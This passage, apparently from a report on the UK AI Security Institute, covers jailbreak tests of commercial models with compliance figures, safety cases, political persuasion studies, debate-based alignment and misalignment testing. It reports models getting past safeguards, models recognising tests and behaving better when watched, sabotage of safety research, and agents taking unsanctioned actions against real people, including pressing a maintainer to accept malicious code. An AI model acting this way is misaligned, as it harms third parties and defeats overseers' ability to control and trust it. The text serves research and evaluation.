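| Success curve with the unprotected assistant | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
| Rate of requests | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
| Time the safeguards cost | Red-team measurements, partly adjusted by experts |

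Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution where a decision depends on its details. They argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That is reasonable if the developer reports how the answer changes with the estimates, because readers could not tell from a single figure how much of it is opinion. Cautious estimates help, but overly cautious ones would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

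After release, far more people will look for jailbreaks, so the example developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. During deployment, a red team keeps testing the safeguards and watches for jailbreak methods circulating among real users. If the developer predicts that risk will cross the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

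Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. They checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, suddenly defeats the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. The argument doesn't work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

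In the same month, Anthropic had to make this kind of argument for a real product in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged that confident numerical estimates of catastrophic risk were "not currently feasible", so it set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in their way. In a public challenge against earlier versions of its defences, 339 people got past the first of eight questions and only four got past all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Converting those 50 hours into a level of risk with the uplift model would require estimates of who might attack and for how long. Anthropic also warned that the deployed defences might be less robust than the ones in the challenge.

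### How safeguards did in tests

In May 2024, basic jailbreaks worked on all four models whose safeguards AISI tested. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better that autumn. According to the joint report on the model, AISI reused, without changes, a known attack it had developed against the previous version. Under this attack, the new model complied with 78% of requests from a public set of harmful questions on a single attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts. The attack barely lowered its accuracy on difficult science questions, from 60.6% to 60.1%. When the model worked as an agent, a different attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

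AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined people. The official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, adds that the results can't establish the model's overall risk, since a company may have other protections. One other attack worked much less well on the new version than on the old, which was some sign of progress, but another worked better.

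In 2025 AISI moved from single tests to longer collaborations. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work from May to August on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. (CAISI was formerly called US AISI.) OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal monitors. AISI sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained its classifiers, the models that detect harmful content.

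According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, an attacker developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them. The ban is an inference, because AISI tested with bans switched off, as in the example safety case.

Anthropic gave AISI and US AISI similar access to the classifiers that protect its Claude models. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI's own post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies for details. The public record of the collaborations therefore comes mostly from the companies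 whose products AISI was testing, and it includes no before-and-after scores.

The Trends Report of December 2025 states that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. An expert took 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The report doesn't name either model. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer. The comparison covers only two models, and AISI cautions that compliance is not the same as risk, because an answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

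Progress elsewhere was much more limited. On one model, an expert needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for another kind. Models whose weights anyone can download were also easy to break, and developers can't patch copies already downloaded. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the variation mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

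In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes hours of expert work a weaker measure of safety, since an attacker with good automation may need much less human time. A developer using the example safety case would have to rerun its red-team tests with the new tools.

### Criticism from safety engineers

In March 2026 three researchers at the University of York, where safety assurance is a long-established field, criticised the whole approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the record of such cases in dangerous industries. That justification no longer holds if the researchers leave out the methods that produced the record.

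Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They worry that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely serves to approve what a company has already built. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft, for example, is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

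AISI had already conceded part of this. Its August 2024 definition of a safety case covered training as well as deployment, and AISI expected safety cases to include evidence about the company's organisation. It also wrote that a full case for a current system might cover safety culture and staff training. Goemans and colleagues described their template as one part of a full case and said that decisions before deployment matter too. The example safety case extends well past release, with continuous testing and a deadline for repairs. The criticism still holds for the period before deployment, because neither the template nor the example shows how a developer should use a safety case to choose its training data or methods.

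Feakins and colleagues also fault the template's notation because the claim about novel cyberattacks rests directly on pieces of evidence, with no argument to connect them. The omission matters because the evidence shows only that the developer will watch for new attacks and respond, not that the response will come in time. Goemans and colleagues list that problem as a defeater and leave it unresolved, so a proper argument at that point would have exposed the gap.

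The charge that the AI work ignores the older assurance field is less convincing. Goemans and colleagues took their notation and some of their structure from the assurance literature and thank Robin Bloomfield, one of its leading authors, for his comments. Feakins and colleagues themselves credit the AI work with rigorous evaluation methods and call it a valuable way to think about deployment risks.

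*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes a different objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that writing a safety case would put researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe, which would worsen their judgement. AISI's answer is to have a red team attack the case before anyone acts on it. That should help if the red team is independent, but in February 2025 AISI expected companies to use safety cases mostly for internal decisions, where independence is hardest to guarantee.

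The missing work on training matters most for models with downloadable weights, because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw the model. The Trends Report mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving harmless ones intact. AISI was unsure how well this would work in practice. A safety case that begins at release would come too late to use this method.

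## Research on societal effects and on alignment

Until early 2025, most of AISI's technical work measured what models could do and how well their safeguards held. During 2025 it published much more on how AI affects its users and on whether models might cause harm without being asked to. The institute changed its name in the same period, and some observers expected its work to narrow.

### The change of name

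Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle promised that its work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had concentrated on security from the start.

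Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He had told AISI to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from. He also wanted it to keep studying risks that come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so alignment research continued after the institute's name changed.

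Axios (2025) linked the renaming to the Trump administration's turn away from safety. That same week, Vice President JD Vance had told the AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described the renaming as a decision to put national security ahead of broader social harms. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, took AISI's partnership with defence scientists as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI. She warned that superficial checks could clear military systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. The press release that announced the new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests.

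AISI's later publications don't fit eWeek's reading well. Bias is not among the six risk areas in AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, but judging by their titles, none of the blog's 2024 posts were about bias either. Work on other social harms grew. The six areas include human influence and societal resilience, and the agenda describes the second as new for 2025. Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to dismiss, because much of the public record on safeguards comes from the companies AISI was testing.

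### Societal resilience

AISI's first post about AI's social effects, "Should AI systems behave like people?" (September 2024), reported a survey on whether the public wants AI to be more human-like. This is probably the same survey of over a thousand people that the agenda describes. Most British respondents thought AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it isn't human. People's survey answers may differ from how they respond to AI in use. In June 2026 AISI followed up with RealityTest, a five-language benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks.

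In October 2024 AISI invited researchers to apply for grants of up to £200,000 each for work on "systemic AI safety", which focuses more on the institutions and services that use AI than on the models themselves. It announced 20 awards in April 2025. At the advertised maximum, these would have cost £4 million in total.

By July AISI had set up a team for this work and explained its plans in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*. The post argues that the greatest risks from a new technology usually come from how people deploy it, and that nobody has reliable data on how different sectors are using advanced AI. The team chose risks that current or near-term systems could cause, that could do serious harm, and that it thought it could track and reduce. It started with four:

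- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, for example in running energy grids
- emotional dependence on chatbots, especially among young people
- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets as AI agents react to one another

The team planned to map who uses AI and for what, including uses that employers haven't approved. It would then study who is most vulnerable and how harm to individuals could spread into a wider crisis, develop indicators to track these risks, and test possible remedies. Its methods included collecting data from the web and running experiments on how people use AI, and the May agenda adds interviews and field observation. AISI also offered outside researchers funding to study the same questions through a Challenge Fund.

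This plan contained no measurements. A scorer can't check for emotional dependence the way it can check whether a model found the hidden flag in a hacking test, and a market crash that AI agents might cause is hard to study before it happens. In 2026, AISI published some of the promised mapping in an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use.

### The persuasion study

AISI had far more data on political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They released the paper in July 2025, and *Science* published it on 4 December.

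Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. One of 19 LLMs then argued for an assigned position, and the participant rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues, balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning positions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and about nine minutes.

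On average, the conditions moved opinion by 9.4 points. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved it by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved it by 11.8. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

The main aim was to find out what makes a model persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
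|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues built the reward model by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A small group with modest computing power could build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the previous year. Training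 models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that post-training (the training a model gets after learning from its main body of text) affects persuasiveness more than size does. The reward model supports this, but the comparison between two versions of GPT-4o is less decisive. The gap between them is 3.5 points, only slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power, and that prediction has a margin of error of about one point either way. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed what it changed between the versions. It is safer to conclude that ordinary product updates can change a model's persuasiveness about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power.

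The small effect of personal information is more surprising, because many people fear that AI will tailor political messages to each voter. None of the three ways of personalising the conversation added more than one point. The most effective strategy was to pack the conversation with checkable claims, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

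Many of these claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's rate fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. The chatbots made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

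The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

The accuracy figures come from a fact-checker that was itself another version of GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers, but the comparison used only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The biggest drops in accuracy were in newer models, whose claims the professionals never checked. As with AISI's other autograders, good agreement on one model's answers may not hold for another's.

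### Voters and chatbots

Two months before the persuasion study, which tested chatbots instructed to persuade, AISI published a study of the more common situation in which someone asks a chatbot for information. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one for political information relevant to their vote. When asked separately in the same survey about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, so the 13% is best read as an upper figure.

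In the first experiment, 1,147 people rated true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot or an internet search, and rated the statements again. The two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison. Research strengthened belief in the true statements and weakened belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes and internet search users in about 20.

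The estimated benefit of research was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues treat this as evidence of equivalence because the range "fully encloses" the effects they had predefined as negligible. Equivalence tests usually require the reverse, that the negligible zone enclose the whole range. The experiment found no sign that chatbots misinform people more than search does, but it does not rule out a difference of up to half the estimated benefit of research.

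In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, GPT-4o was no more influential when instructed to persuade or to flatter the user's existing views. This seems to conflict with the persuasion study, but the tasks differed. These participants were researching factual statements, while those in the persuasion study were discussing a political opinion with a chatbot that argued for one side. Both results can be true if it is easier to persuade people to support a policy than to believe a false statement they have set out to check.

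Luettgau and colleagues tested short sessions in one country with a few mainstream models, and left out models known for strong political leanings. They also point out that search engines and chatbots have become less distinct since the experiment, because search engines now include AI summaries and chatbots now search the web. One author works at Anthropic, whose Claude was among the chatbots tested, and Khlaaf had warned about this kind of tie. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concluded that worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but noted that models were becoming more persuasive.

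### From opinions to actions

Neither study measured what people did afterwards. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. It also led people to give a little more money to the organisation behind the petition.

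This study shows that the ranking of methods in the *Science* paper is a poor guide to which ones would get people to act. The instruction to use facts was again among the best at changing opinions, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. That finding is weaker because the first experiment compared only 15 conditions, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

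*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved people's views about five points further than the debaters and professional canvassers did, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). But Tadepalli finds no evidence of persuasion on this scale outside experiments, and Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), argues that it may be hard to turn this ability into real influence. The most likely obstacle is attention, since all of AISI's participants were paid and few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a political chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this limit in both papers.

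### The alignment agenda

In March 2025 AISI published a post on the gap between what AI can do and the measures available to make it safe, outlining its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. The research agenda two months later went into detail. It states that no known method reliably prevents a sufficiently capable AI system from getting around its safeguards and causing harm. AISI therefore wanted to work on alignment, making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, as well as on outside restraints. (It also published research on containing models that may be misaligned.)

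The alignment team started with honesty because a dishonest system could hide information its overseers need, and because researchers could use an honest one to help with the rest of the alignment problem. Honesty isn't enough for that, since an honest AI doing research can still be wrong.

It is hard to reward an AI system for honesty when its work is too complex for a person to check. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't need to solve the whole problem, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. If the best way to win is to tell the truth, training a model to win debates should also train it to be honest.

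AISI's planned safety case would build on this with what the agenda calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a mathematical proof that if training has converged, meaning that the model has settled on the best strategy, then some claim about the model is true. The developer would have to support each of the following steps:

1. The rules of the debate make honesty the winning strategy.
2. Training has explored enough possible strategies for the model to find that one.
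3. The model stays honest when it meets new kinds of tasks, because training continues while people use it.
4. The occasional dishonest answer that remains can't do serious damage.

Each step has an unsolved problem. The best known is the "obfuscated arguments" problem, which affects the first step. A dishonest debater can quickly produce a long argument that contains an error, and an honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error in any feasible amount of time. AISI was optimistic about solving this problem, though perhaps only under strict assumptions. Human judges also make systematic mistakes that a debater could learn to exploit.

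The second step depends on evidence that training has converged, because the proof applies only if it has. A model that never tried the honest strategy might settle on something worse. The fourth step matters because continued training makes a model honest only on average. One dishonest answer in a thousand may do little harm when people combine many answers, but it could be disastrous if that answer controls something important. The agenda therefore calls for experiments on whether debate improves performance and whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice. Its contribution in 2025 was to divide the problem into parts that other researchers could work on.

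AISI also began paying others to do alignment research, through a fund called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects, and new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to these projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each, more than twice the maximum for a systemic safety grant. According to a UK government factsheet, the fund addresses risks such as "unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control".

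### Testing for misaligned behaviour

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, while misalignment tests measure whether it would do so without being told to. Researchers call it "scheming" when an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. AISI planned to test for such behaviour, but in July 2025 twelve of its own researchers criticised the existing evidence.

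*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and that research on scheming faces the same dangers. For example, a striking transcript may show a model deceiving someone without showing how often this happens or whether the model has any lasting goal. This criticism concerns the quality of the evidence, so it gives no reason to think that models don't scheme, but it does set a standard for AISI's own tests.

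In November 2025 AISI published its alignment tests of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it published an update on its methods for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Such sabotage matters because developers hope to hand much of this research to AI, and sabotaged results could make a later model appear safer than it is. Another post that month discussed how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its users' intentions.

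Rare behaviour is hard to catch in such tests. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of detecting it, and evaluators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. The agenda also raises the possibility that a model deliberately misbehaves only rarely to avoid detection.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Making the scenario more realistic helps only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed-off environment and took some precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

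In the summer of 2026 AISI saw misaligned behaviour outside any scenario, when agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI later identified the model as Mythos 5 and examined why it had done so. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, an objection Summerfield and colleagues had made to anecdotes. In September AISI published a test that simulates such attacks, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than OpenAI's earlier models.
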